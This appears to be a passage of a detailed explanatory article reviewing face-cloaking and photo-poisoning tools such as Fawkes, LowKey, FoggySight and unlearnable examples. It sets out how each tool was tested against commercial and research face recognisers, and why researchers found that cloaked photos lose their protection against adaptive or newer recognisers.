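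Cloaks that shared a target lowered the confidence more than cloaks with separate targets, probably because a shared target pulled all the stored photos in the same direction, while separate targets left them scattered around the true face. Janssen and Carton point out that the choice of target could also harm a bystander. If a wanted person cloaked their photos using an innocent citizen as the target, and the police built a gallery from those photos, the citizen could trigger a match.

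When half of the user's photos were uncloaked, the average confidence was within one percentage point of the figure for a gallery with no cloaked photos. Shan told UChicago CS that Fawkes works as long as a person's cloaked photos outnumber the uncloaked ones. The team's own laboratory test had already contradicted this, since protection collapsed at a much smaller share of uncloaked photos.

Janssen and Carton also added 83 people from the PubFig collection, for a total of 124 identities, and repeated the test with the mid setting. The average confidence stayed at 88.9%. The score therefore seems to measure how similar the probe is to the photos stored under one name, regardless of who else is in the gallery. If so, the result depends partly on the operator's cut-off. The lowest score for any probe was 74.9%, at the high setting, so an operator who required 80% would have missed some probes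 at that setting, while one who accepted 70% would have missed none. Janssen and Carton could not find out Azure's default cut-off.

This later experiment used a different person and different software from the original. Even the high setting ran at most 500 steps, half as many as in the published laboratory tests, although its limit on visible changes was slightly higher. Janssen and Carton had no earlier Azure results for the same photos, so they could show that the released tool failed in January 2021 but not that it had ever worked. LowKey's developers also tested Fawkes on Azure and Rekognition and found it ineffective.

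Version 0.3 still produced the artefacts. The high setting left blue spots resembling bruises on the face, and a visible rectangle on a photo taken in poor light. Janssen and Carton judged this by eye, without a survey, but their description matches what Chen and colleagues found on other large photos. So the setting that lowered Azure's confidence the most was also the one people would be least willing to use on a profile picture.

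### Could a platform cloak everyone's photos?

Cloaking by hand leaves old photos unprotected and depends on users remembering to do it. Zhao therefore hoped that a large platform would do it for them. He told Hill that Facebook could cloak people's photos and show only the cloaked versions publicly. A Facebook spokesman did not rule this out and mentioned a team that was exploring such technology. Shan was an intern on that team at the time.

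To see what this would require, Janssen and Carton built a website that cloaked uploaded pictures at the min setting. They tested it on a laptop with a modest graphics processor, using small pictures of 640 by 480 pixels. One picture took 90 seconds, including nearly 31 seconds for the program to start. Three pictures took 104 seconds, five took 121 and ten took 160, so each additional picture added about 8 seconds. The program needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory even for a single picture.

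At that rate, a platform that received a million small photos a day would need about 90 such laptops running continuously. A large company could easily afford that, and the code could be made faster, since it mostly used only one of the processor's eight threads. But these times are for 20 optimisation steps, and the high setting, which allows 25 times as many, didn't prevent recognition on Azure either. Janssen and Carton advised against using the tool on large systems and doubted that a social network would want to be responsible for making its users look bruised.

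### What changed at Azure

On 28 January 2021, the Fawkes team wrote in a notice on its website, which Janssen and Carton quote, that Microsoft had significantly changed the model behind Azure's face service. The team said that the change included general improvements, and that its own experiments "seem to indicate" that Microsoft had also trained Azure to resist the specific version of Fawkes in circulation.

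In the notice, the team reported that Azure now recognised people despite their cloaks, and inferred that Azure had changed. The Amsterdam results support the observation, and the team had little reason to announce a failure that had not happened. The inference is also plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the team alone, because only they had results from before and after the supposed change. The notice did not include figures on how much protection had fallen.

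Microsoft may have aimed the change at Fawkes, or an ordinary upgrade could have had the same effect. The Fawkes code was free, so any engineer could have used it to produce cloaked photos for training. Before the release, Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, had told Vice that companies would modify their algorithms if Fawkes became popular. But a new extractor that copes better with poor lighting, compression and odd angles may also be less sensitive to cloaks, even if the people who trained it had never heard of Fawkes.

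By May 2021, the team was less sure of the cause. In an MIT Technology Review article, reposted on Behance as *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, Wenger said of Azure, "It suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images that we had generated." She added, "We don't know what happened." According to the article, Microsoft may have changed its algorithm, or the system may have seen so many pictures from Fawkes users that it learned to recognise them.

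For the second possibility to be true, Microsoft would have had to collect cloaked photos, deliberately or not, and train a new extractor on them. People uploading cloaked photos to Azure would not have been enough, because an upload does not retrain the extractor.

Fairly simple experiments could have helped identify the cause. If Microsoft had trained Azure specifically against Fawkes, the new model should have resisted Fawkes cloaks much better than equally strong cloaks computed another way. A general improvement would have raised its resistance to both kinds. Researchers could also have run the same cloaked photos through an older numbered version of Microsoft's model, if it was still available. It is reasonable to conclude that Fawkes 0.3 failed on Azure in January 2021, but without such a comparison, the claim that Microsoft targeted it remains a guess.

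The cause matters to users. If Microsoft had trained its model against one version of Fawkes, a new version with different cloaks might restore protection. If extractors were getting better in general, every cloak would probably weaken with time, even on services whose owners had made no effort to defeat it.

Microsoft seems never to have explained the change in public. Before the release, Microsoft and Megvii had declined interview requests from Vice, and Amazon had not responded. Outsiders would now find it harder to repeat the test. Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that existing customers would lose access to face recognition after June 2023 unless it had approved their application.

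### Version 1.0

According to Behance, the team released version 1.0 in late April 2021 and said it worked against Azure again. Wenger gave no protection rate for it in the article and called the episode "another cat-and-mouse arms race". NDTV, an Indian news outlet, reported that Fawkes was unable to trick Azure for only a brief period, although about three months passed between the notice and the update. Other researchers later tested versions 0.3 and 1.0 on recognisers they could examine more closely.

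Users had no way to check the team's claim themselves. On the download page for version 1.0.0, Shan and colleagues answered a question about how people can know their images are secure by promising scripts for testing the protection "shortly". The promise was still on the page for version 1.0.4, the latest package, in which they had dropped the min setting.

BGR suggests testing a cloaked photo at home by uploading it and the original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test because the chatbot compares two nearly identical pictures, whereas a recogniser searches a gallery of cloaked photos for a match to a new, clean one. It also gives a clean photo to another technology company.

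At the end of 2021, Ledford published an independent comparison of match scores and image quality for Fawkes and LowKey in *An Assessment of Image-Cloaking Techniques Against Automated Face Recognition for Biometric Privacy*, a master's thesis at the Florida Institute of Technology. The two tools had complementary strengths and weaknesses in preventing identification and preserving image quality. Ledford concluded that any cloak meant for social media is strictly constrained, because it must change a photo enough to improve privacy measurably while keeping its appearance acceptable.

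Development then slowed. BGR dates the app's last update to May 2022, and Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to its code in August 2023. In early 2026 the app was still available for Windows, Mac and Linux but not for phones, so people had to move phone pictures to a computer to cloak them.

A new version also did not protect photos that people had already posted. Janssen and Carton compared cloaking to encryption, where someone who keeps an encrypted message can read it after a way to break the cipher becomes known. After the Azure change, users could cloak their original photos again with version 1.0 and replace the ones online, but copies that an operator had already scraped would still carry the old cloak.

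## 2021: LowKey and other ways to corrupt the match

In January 2021, the month the Fawkes team announced that Azure could recognise cloaked faces, a group from the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy published a rival tool. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) argued that Fawkes's developers had designed and tested it for the wrong kind of recogniser. The new tool cut the share of probe photos that Amazon's Rekognition matched to the right person from 93.7% to 0.6%, but it protected people much less well on full-size photos.

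### The objections to Fawkes

The main objection is to the assumption that an operator trains a model on each person's photos. According to Cherepanova and colleagues, high-performing systems use a large, already trained network and compare embeddings, so a cloak has to defeat a nearest-neighbour search. Shan and colleagues had run most of their tests on classifiers.

The networks differed too. Developers of commercial recognisers train their extractors with loss functions made for faces (a loss function computes the error that training tries to reduce). Two well-known ones, ArcFace and CosFace, require a training photo to match its own person better than anyone else by a set margin, much as FaceNet's triplets do. ArcFace applies the margin to an angle between vectors, and CosFace applies it to the cosine of that angle. This training packs each person's photos closely together and leaves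 wide gaps between people, so a cloak probably has to move a photo further before it matches someone else better.

Cherepanova and colleagues also criticised the commercial tests of Fawkes for using a gallery of only 50 images, but it is not clear that a small gallery made Fawkes look more effective. When LowKey did slightly worse on a second photo collection, its developers attributed this to the smaller gallery, which contained fewer strangers for the recogniser to confuse with the user.

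They also complained that the cloaks were plainly visible, that Fawkes had no app or web tool, and that Shan and colleagues had counted only the recogniser's first answer.

### Why fiftieth place matters

Police forces often ask a facial recognition system for a list of candidates. Del Greco (2019) told Congress on the FBI's behalf that the bureau's system returns 2 to 50 people, 20 by default, and that officers then review the photos by hand. The FBI's accuracy figure was also for a list. A list of 50 included the right person 86% of the time, according to *FBI Face Recognition Technology* (2016) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

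The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how far down a list investigators may go. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructed the search. Michigan State Police used two matching programs to compare a poor still from a shop's security video with about 49 million images. Each program returned 243 candidates. An expired driving-licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list, and none of his photos appeared on the other. An analyst picked him out by eye. Police arrested him in January 2020, and four days later the detective on the case concluded that he was not the man in the video.

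If a test counts only the top match, a cloak that moves someone from first place to ninth looks successful but still leaves them exposed to a search like this one. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore reported rank-50 accuracy, which counts a search as successful if the right person appears among the 50 closest gallery photos.

Cloaking could not have changed the search that led to Williams, because Michigan's gallery held licence, arrest and prison photos taken by the state. The rank-50 results matter for police searches of scraped collections such as Clearview's.

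### How LowKey computes a cloak

LowKey has no target person and simply moves a photo's embedding away from where it started. In essence, the software looks for the altered photo *x*′ that maximises

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here *x* is the original photo and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the surrogate models. LowKey uses four, made by training each of two 152-layer network designs once with the ArcFace loss and once with the CosFace loss. A change that moves the embedding in all four models raises every part of the sum instead of just one, so the search favours changes that are likely to work on a fifth model, such as Amazon's.

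*A* stands for the recogniser's preprocessing, which here ends with a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels. The software includes these steps in its calculation, so a change that shrinking would erase does not improve the result.

*G* is a slight blur. The first squared distance measures how far the cloaked photo's embedding has moved, and the second measures this after blurring. Including the second distance leads the software to make broad, soft changes that an operator cannot smooth away.

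The last term discourages visible changes to the photo. It uses LPIPS, which feeds both versions of the photo to a separate network, trained on pictures of everyday objects, and measures how much that network's responses differ. The weight α, normally 0.05, sets the strength of this penalty. LowKey penalises even the smallest change but, unlike Fawkes, sets no fixed limit on the total change, so the same settings can alter one photo much more than another. The penalty covers the whole photo, which prevents the visible rectangle around the face that Janssen and Carton noticed with Fawkes.

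In each of 50 steps, the software moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, whichever direction raises the total. This took an average of 32 seconds per photo on one graphics card, compared with 54 seconds for Fawkes.

Tests on eight recognisers the group had trained support two of these design choices. Cloaks computed on a single 50-layer network cut that network's rank-50 accuracy to 0.4%, but another of the eight still listed the right person among its top 50 matches for 53% of probes. With all four surrogates together, rank-50 accuracy was between 0.6% and 5.5% on every recogniser. The cloaks also worked on the four recognisers that had not served as surrogates, where accuracy was 2.4% to 4.2%. This was still a fairly easy test of transfer, because all eight networks had been trained on the same collection of about five million photos. On UMDFaces, the second set of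 test photos, the range across the eight was 4.5% to 15.1%.

When an operator blurred photos before matching them, the blur term cut the share of probes for which the recognisers ranked the right person first from between 13% and 23% to at most 1%. Blurring lowered first-place accuracy on unprotected people from about 96% to between 84% and 90%, but it did not reduce rank-50 accuracy. An operator who works from lists of candidates therefore loses almost no accuracy by blurring, although it had seemed self-defeating in the tests of Fawkes, so a cloak needs to work on blurred photos too.

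### The cloud tests

For the commercial tests, Cherepanova and colleagues used FaceScrub, which has more than 100,000 photos of 530 people. They put nine tenths of each person's photos in the gallery and kept the rest as clean probes. They then chose 100 people at random and cloaked all of their gallery photos. They added a million photos of strangers to the Rekognition gallery. Azure accepts only people with known names, so its gallery contained just the 530 people from FaceScrub. For comparison, they ran the public Fawkes code at its highest setting.

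| Gallery photos of the 100 people | Rekognition, rank 1 | Rekognition, rank 50 | Azure, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

With Fawkes, the right person came first about 16 percentage points less often on both services. But on Rekognition, nearly everyone it displaced from first place was still on the list of 50, where accuracy fell by only half a point. Someone whose photos a police analyst might search would therefore have gained almost no protection.

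These results are far below the 100% protection that Shan and colleagues had reported on both services. Both findings can be accurate, because Shan and colleagues tested one person with 32 probes and cloaks made in their own laboratory. Fawkes did just as badly on Amazon's service as on Microsoft's Azure, which suggests that the released version was too weak in general and gives less reason to suspect that Microsoft had trained Azure against it.

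LowKey's developers were testing a competing tool when they evaluated Fawkes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of data poisoning, also describes Fawkes as ineffective against real-world systems, but two of LowKey's developers co-wrote it. Janssen and Carton's experiment is better corroboration because they had no tool of their own to promote. Neither their experiment nor the LowKey test covered version 1.0 of Fawkes.

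LowKey's cloaks still worked after JPEG compression, which raised Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy from 2.4% to 3.8% and Azure's rank-1 accuracy from 0.1% to 0.2%. But these tests covered only two services in one month. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found LowKey ineffective against a recogniser built on CLIP, an OpenAI image model from January 2021.

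### Full-size photos and fainter cloaks

In a further, rarely quoted test, Cherepanova and colleagues used full-size photos of ten people, with an average of 17 gallery photos and 20 probes per person, and varied the cloak's strength by changing the number of steps.

| Steps | Rekognition, rank 1 | Rekognition, rank 50 | Azure, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
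| 20 | 34.0% | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| 30 | 20.5% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| 40 | 14.5% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

Even at the strongest setting, Rekognition listed the right person for about one probe in three. The last 20 steps made the cloak more visible but lowered that figure by only four percentage points. LowKey's developers explain that the services' face detection, alignment and resizing affect large photos more, and they advise people to use small ones. Most phone photos are large, so a typical user should expect results closer to these than to the 2.4% in the main test. With only ten people, though, this test can't give a precise estimate.

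Cutting the gallery from 17 photos per person to five reduced rank-50 accuracy from 32.5% to 11%. This is roughly what we would expect if every cloaked photo had the same independent chance of appearing among the 50 closest matches. The 17-photo result implies a chance of about 2.3% per photo, which gives 11% for five photos. On the same assumption, a person with 100 cloaked photos online would be on the list for about 90% of probes. That is probably too high, because some probes are easier to match than others and would account for many of the hits. Still, each extra photo gives the operator of a nearest-neighbour search another chance of a match. This reverses the advice to Fawkes users to post more cloaked photos, and Cherepanova and colleagues suggest changing one's profile picture less often.

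The probe matters as well. When they shrank the probes to resemble low-resolution security footage, rank-50 accuracy dropped from 32.5% to 19%.

Cherepanova and colleagues also tried to make the cloak less noticeable by raising α from 0.05 to 0.08, this time under the conditions of the main test. The cloaked photos looked modestly better, but Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy rose sevenfold, from 2.4% to 17.2%, and Azure's rank-1 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. At normal strength, LowKey changes the texture of the skin and adds spots. The researchers call both tools' cloaks noticeable and suspect that nobody can fool the best recognisers without visible changes.

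LowKey runs on a website, so people don't have to install anything, but they must send their unaltered photos to the university. According to the site, LowKey keeps photos and email addresses only until it has processed them, which usually takes about 30 seconds.

### FoggySight: hiding behind other people's photos

Neither Fawkes nor LowKey does much for someone whose clean photos are already in a gallery. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) found that altering all future photos was not enough for such a person to escape recognition while clean ones remained. Their scheme relies on other people instead.

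In FoggySight, volunteers called protectors alter photos of their own faces so that the embeddings land close to those of a person they want to help, say Alice. They post these decoys under their own names, and the operator scrapes them. When somebody later searches with an unaltered photo of Alice, the decoys should fill the top of the results and push her real photos down. Shan and colleagues had Alice set up a decoy account for herself, whereas FoggySight spreads the decoys over many real people.

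To make a decoy from a photo *x*, the software looks for the change δ that minimises

D(f(x + δ), v), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*D* is the squared distance between embeddings after scaling both to length one, *v* is the point to aim for, and ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. Evtimov and colleagues worked mostly on how to choose *v*. They compared the options on 19 people with 50 photos each, using the operator's own network to compute the decoys. One of Alice's real photos still came first in 80% to 90% of searches when every volunteer aimed at the same photo of her, but in only about 20% when each decoy was aimed at a randomly chosen photo of her. Aiming at the average of her embeddings was less effective than random photos at keeping her out of first place, but it needed fewer decoys and kept more of her photos out of long lists of results.

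Volunteers need to post two to four decoys for every clean photo of Alice if they have access to the operator's network, and many more if they don't. To bring Azure's identification rate below 10%, Evtimov and colleagues used 36 decoys for every clean photo and raised ε from 0.04 to 0.5. If Alice had 50 clean photos online, her friends would have to post 1,800 heavily altered pictures of themselves.

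The decoys could not keep Alice off long lists. With randomly chosen aiming points, every list of 100 photos still included at least one of hers. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a list full of different people leaves the searcher unsure who is in the probe. That would hold if the searcher relied on the software alone, but a decoy still looks like the volunteer to a person. An analyst who compares faces, as the one in Michigan did, could discard the decoys and keep Alice. Evtimov and colleagues say the scheme is unsuitable for people who need to prevent discovery.

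The volunteers also take a risk. If one of them supplies most of the decoys, a search for Alice will point to that person, who may then suffer the harm intended for Alice. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a central coordinator spread the decoys evenly. Given what happened to Williams after one poor match, even an evenly spread risk might deter volunteers.

### Spoiling the training data

LowKey and FoggySight corrupt the gallery and leave the extractor intact. In 2021, two other groups tried to make photos useless for training a network.

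Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, added what they call error-minimising noise. A network learns by correcting its errors, so they computed noise that makes the error on each training photo as small as possible:

min_θ Σ min_δ L(F(x + δ; θ), y)

*F* is the network, θ its internal settings, *y* the correct label and *L* the loss. The software alternates between training the network and adjusting the noise. A network that later trains on these photos can get the right answers from the noise alone, so it may learn little about the face.

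Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, from the same university as most of LowKey's developers, got a stronger effect by a different route. They started with a network that had already learned from clean photos, with settings θ*, and assigned each person *y* another person *g*(*y*). Then they minimised

Σ L(F(x + δ; θ*), g(y))

This makes the finished network mistake Alice's photos for, say, Diana's. The photos still carry Alice's name, so a new network that trains on them learns to associate Diana's features with Alice and does not recognise Alice in a clean photo. Fowl and colleagues confirmed this explanation by training a network on dog pictures altered to resemble cats. The network then classified unaltered cats as dogs.

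Both groups tested their methods on faces from the WebFace collection, altering only the photos of the people they wanted to protect. Fowl and colleagues report that a network trained on clean photos named those people correctly 86% of the time. The figure was 16% when the photos were altered with error-minimising noise and 8% with their own method. No pixel value changed by more than 8 levels out of 255.

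These figures apply to an operator who trains a network directly on the protected people's photos and uses it to name them, a practice LowKey's developers considered unrealistic. In a gallery search, the extractor only has to tell faces apart, and it can learn to do that from other people's photos. Huang and colleagues found that an extractor still learned this unless they altered the entire training set. When they did, it scored 0.53 at judging whether two photos showed the same person, while guessing would score 0.5.

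A small amount of clean data is enough to undo the effect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, Fowl and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy from about 95% to 6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. When they left a tenth of the pictures clean, accuracy was 85%, slightly higher than the 82% that a network reached with the clean tenth alone. Fowl and colleagues had in mind social media companies, which could alter every photo before showing it to the public and would also keep competitors from using the data, though they could not alter copies that others had already scraped.

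An operator can also change how the network trains. Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes, brought accuracy on the fully altered CIFAR-10 set back up to 83%. But it takes much more computation, and on a larger collection of clean pictures it lowered a network's accuracy from 76% to 48%. Fu et al. (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed error-minimising noise to withstand adversarial training. Contrastive learning is another way around the 2021 noise. It trains a network without labels by teaching it that two edited versions of one picture belong together. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, reported that a network trained this way still extracted useful features from the altered pictures. Researchers have continued to look for noise that is harder to defeat, including for facial photos in *Unlearnable Faces*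 (2026).

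## 2021 to 2022: why photos already cloaked lost their protection

In August 2020, Clearview and the Fawkes team disagreed about old photos as well as cloaked ones. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Hill that billions of unmodified photos were already online, so it was "almost certainly too late" to perfect such a tool and deploy it widely. Ben Zhao replied through UChicago CS that those photos were irrelevant because nearly all of them show other people, and that each user's cloaked photos would in time outnumber their older ones. He also said that Ton-That's idea of training on cloaked photos "does not work against a poisoning attack".

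Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both of Zhao's claims on Fawkes and LowKey. They trained a model that recognised people despite their cloaks, and found that a single uncloaked photo can undo the protection of all the cloaked ones. Some recognisers that had not been trained against cloaks also resisted them.

### The user has to move first

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described cloaking as a game with many rounds, because people keep posting photos and operators keep scraping them. In each round, the user cloaks new photos with whatever tool is available and posts them. The operator adds them to the collection, and can then build a recogniser from any of the photos collected so far, by any method known at that point. Earlier researchers had treated cloaking as a single exchange, in which the operator builds a recogniser from the user's cloaked photos, and the user wins if the cloak is faint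 enough and the recogniser misidentifies an uncloaked photo of the user.

Once the operator has copied a photo, the user can't change its cloak, but the operator can change the recogniser and run the photo through it again as often as they like. Suppose that in 2023 an operator finds a method that defeats every cloak used up to 2021. They can then build the gallery from photos collected up to 2021. A better cloaking tool released in 2024 would not help the user, because the operator does not need any later photos.

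This strategy works as long as the user's face stays much the same. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research in which a recogniser trained on photos of people at 20 could reliably recognise them at 30. A cloak may therefore have to mislead every recogniser that operators adopt over the following decade.

The operator also has better information than the user. A cloaking tool has to be public for ordinary people to use it, so the operator can run it on as many photos as they want, but the user usually can't test a cloak on the operator's recogniser.

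Carlini (2022), one of the four researchers, listed protection against face recognition among the things that poisoning cannot do, and wrote the requirement as "∃ adversarial examples ∀ models", meaning that there must exist altered photos that mislead all models. Evasion requires much less, because the operator has to choose a model before someone walks past the camera in patterned glasses, and the pattern only has to mislead that one model.

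Wenger had described the contest between Fawkes and Azure as an arms race. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no such race is possible, because users cannot change a photo that the operator already holds.

### How they set up the tests

The experiments used a version of FaceScrub with just over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity served as the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put 70% of each person's photos in the gallery and kept the rest as clean probes. They cloaked all of the user's gallery photos at the tool's strongest setting and left the other 529 people's photos clean. The recogniser gave each probe the name attached to the closest gallery photo. The researchers repeated this with 20 users and averaged the protection rates.

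"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested cloaks from Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020), LowKey (January 2021) and Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021). For the facial recognition operator, it used seven feature extractors, including both networks that the two Fawkes versions had used to compute their cloaks.

### An operator who trains against the cloaks

The adaptive operator, who trains a model specifically to resist known cloaking tools, started with an extractor called WebFace. Before that training, WebFace misidentified 55% to 77% of protected users' probes, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not cloaked their photos. The cloaks clearly worked, though WebFace still recognised the user in at least 23% of probes.

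The operator then took clean photos of 265 other celebrities, cloaked them with the public tools, and trained the extractor to produce similar embeddings for each person's clean and cloaked photos. The operator did not need to know how the tools worked internally. Afterwards, the error rate for people with cloaked photos was no higher than for anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a 2023 commentary in ICLR Blogposts, puts it at 5% to 8% for both groups.

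The operator had cloaked the practice photos, so Zhao's objection that nobody could tell cloaked photos from clean ones did not apply. Zhao had also compared Ton-That's plan to adversarial training. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain that the comparison fails because the cloak on a scraped photo is fixed. A network can learn to resist it much more easily than the perturbations in adversarial training, which are recomputed as the network changes.

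ICLR Blogposts object that the method would not scale to systems that process millions of photos, because the operator has to supply the clean pictures. This does not seem a serious obstacle, since the extractor learned from 265 people and then worked on people outside that group. It also worked on PubFig, a separate collection that provided none of the training photos. An operator would have to repeat the work for each new cloaking tool, but not for each new user. The operator might also get some of the clean photos without seeking them out, since many people who cloak their photos also have clean ones online.

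The operator's training covered all three sets of cloaks, so the experiment shows that an operator can defeat tools they have a copy of, but not how well the same extractor would work against an unfamiliar tool.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested the kind of classifier that the Fawkes team had assumed. With a simple classifier on top of the ordinary WebFace extractor, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey gave protection rates of at least 93%, compared with 73% to 77% in a nearest-neighbour search. LowKey's developers had criticised the Fawkes team for testing mostly on classifiers, and this result suggests that such tests make cloaks look stronger than they would be in a nearest-neighbour search. After the operator's special training, the protection disappeared with both methods.

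### Spotting cloaked photos

Shan and colleagues had claimed that Fawkes's cloaks resisted detection. The detectors they tried looked for odd patterns among embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues instead trained an ordinary image network to tell cloaked photos from clean ones, using pictures of 25 people, and tested it on 20 others.

The detector flagged 99.8% of the photos cloaked with LowKey or the high mode of Fawkes 1.0 (its recall), and 99.8% of the photos it flagged really were cloaked (its precision). Recall was still 98.4% for the low mode of Fawkes, which makes fainter cloaks. A detector trained only on Fawkes cloaks found 99.8% of LowKey cloaks, but one trained only on LowKey cloaks found 44% of Fawkes cloaks.

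An operator could discard the flagged photos and keep any clean ones of the same person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that mistakes would matter little, because the operator would lose only a few usable pictures. They also raise the more worrying possibility that police might take an interest in people whose photos are found to be cloaked.

For that purpose, the detector would be less reliable than its test scores imply, because half of the test photos were cloaked, whereas cloaked photos must be rare online. Precision and recall of 99.8% in a half-and-half test imply that the detector wrongly flags about 0.2% of clean photos. If one photo in a thousand were cloaked, then in a million photos it would correctly flag about 1,000 and wrongly flag about 2,000, so two in three flags would be false. Several flagged photos from the same account would be much stronger evidence of cloaking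 than a single one.

### An operator who knows nothing about cloaks

The waiting operator waits for a newer recogniser and runs the old photos through it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated this by running cloaked photos through extractors that nobody had trained against cloaks. The newest were MagFace, released in March 2021, and a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

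| Cloaks | Extractors they misled | Extractors they did not mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | WebFace, its own surrogate | The other six |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, its own surrogate (100% error), and the other older extractors | MagFace, CLIP |
| LowKey | All the conventional face extractors, including MagFace | CLIP |

The release dates weaken the evidence for Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' conclusion that protection fades as recognisers improve. Fawkes 0.3 also failed on extractors older than itself, so its cloaks had never transferred well. Fawkes 1.0 failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey still worked on MagFace, which came out two months after LowKey. These tests show that a cloak can fail on an extractor its makers did not plan for, leaving the user unprotected, but they do not measure how quickly a working cloak loses its protection.

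The CLIP result also needs qualifying, because an operator could not simply have downloaded the model. As released, CLIP identified 83% of clean FaceScrub probes, and LowKey raised its error rate to only 29%. Further training on faces brought its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then blended the internal settings of the two versions. The blend identified 92% of clean probes and had an error rate of 16% for LowKey users.

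LowKey therefore doubled this model's error rate, but the model still identified about five in six probes correctly. An operator who had never heard of cloaks would have had little reason to choose the blend over the more accurate version, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues seem to have chosen it partly because it did well against LowKey. They also say they know of no face recognition system built on CLIP. The experiment is better read as evidence that a quite different kind of network can resist LowKey than as a test of an operator who merely waited.

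An operator might hesitate to give up a few points of accuracy to recognize the few people who cloak their photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by using two models. MagFace, which on its own identified 96.6% of clean probes correctly, handled every search first. The system used the more robust model only if MagFace found no close match, which happened for fewer than 2% of clean probes. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the robust model's resistance to cloaks.

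The worked example from the Fawkes tests shows why this works. A clean probe of Alice is about 3.2 away from B, the nearest other person, and 9 away from her own cloaked photos. A system that expects two photos of one person to be much closer together can treat these distances as a sign of a problem and try another model. Users could try to prevent this by cloaking their photos to resemble each other's, so that a search returns a close but wrong match. The operator could respond by checking whether the matching gallery photo is cloaked.

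If police officers review the results by hand, the operator can show them the best match from each model. The two models evidently made different mistakes, since these two matches included the right person more often than MagFace's top two, which did so 96.8% of the time.

### Switching to a newer cloak

Many people who had used Fawkes 0.3 presumably switched to version 1.0 after the Azure change. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested how well switching would work against Celeb1M, the extractor that version 1.0 misled every time. They cloaked half of a user's gallery photos with version 0.3 and the other half with version 1.0. The error rate was 6%, roughly the same as for an unprotected person.

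The old cloaks had no effect on Celeb1M, so half of the gallery was in practice uncloaked. The recogniser could still identify people from that half, so the new cloaks made no difference even though they worked perfectly.

### How old perturbations fare on new models

The clearest evidence of how time affects this protection comes from a test on everyday pictures instead of faces. The pictures came from ImageNet, a standard collection that models sort into categories, and researchers have published many models for it over the years. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues imagined a person in 2015 who altered pictures to mislead four of the best models of that time. Those models placed the correct category among their top five answers for 93% of the clean pictures and 0% of the altered ones.

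They then showed the same altered pictures to 14 other models, dating from December 2015 to October 2020. Six of them illustrate the range:

| Model | Year | Top five, clean | Top five, altered | First answer, clean | First answer, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 93% | 36% | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 94% | 39% | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 95% | 58% | 80% | 25% |
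| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 98% | 79% | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 97% | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 97% | 86% | 83% | 57% |

None of these models was trained specifically against the 2015 alterations, yet the best of them gradually recovered most of what the alterations had hidden. The 2019 model in the table did much worse than the one from 2018, so an operator can't count on every upgrade to improve recognition. In 2020, the alterations still cut the share of correct first answers from 83% to 57%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call them nearly ineffective against later models, which is fair for the top-five results but too strong for the first answers.

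If a person has many cloaked photos in a gallery, a new extractor that defeats the cloak on only some of them may still be able to identify that person.

### Why one clean photo is enough

Suppose Alice has posted a hundred cloaked photos, all with embeddings at (9,0), and a friend has posted one clean photo of her. Photos of the same person vary a little, so the friend's photo has an embedding at (1,1), while a new camera picture of Alice has one at (0,0). The distance between these two is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, which is less than the distance of 3.2 to B. The system therefore returns Alice's name, and would do so however many cloaked photos she had posted at (9,0).

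Radiya-Dixit and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. When they cloaked all but one of a user's gallery photos, the existing tools lost most of their protective effect.

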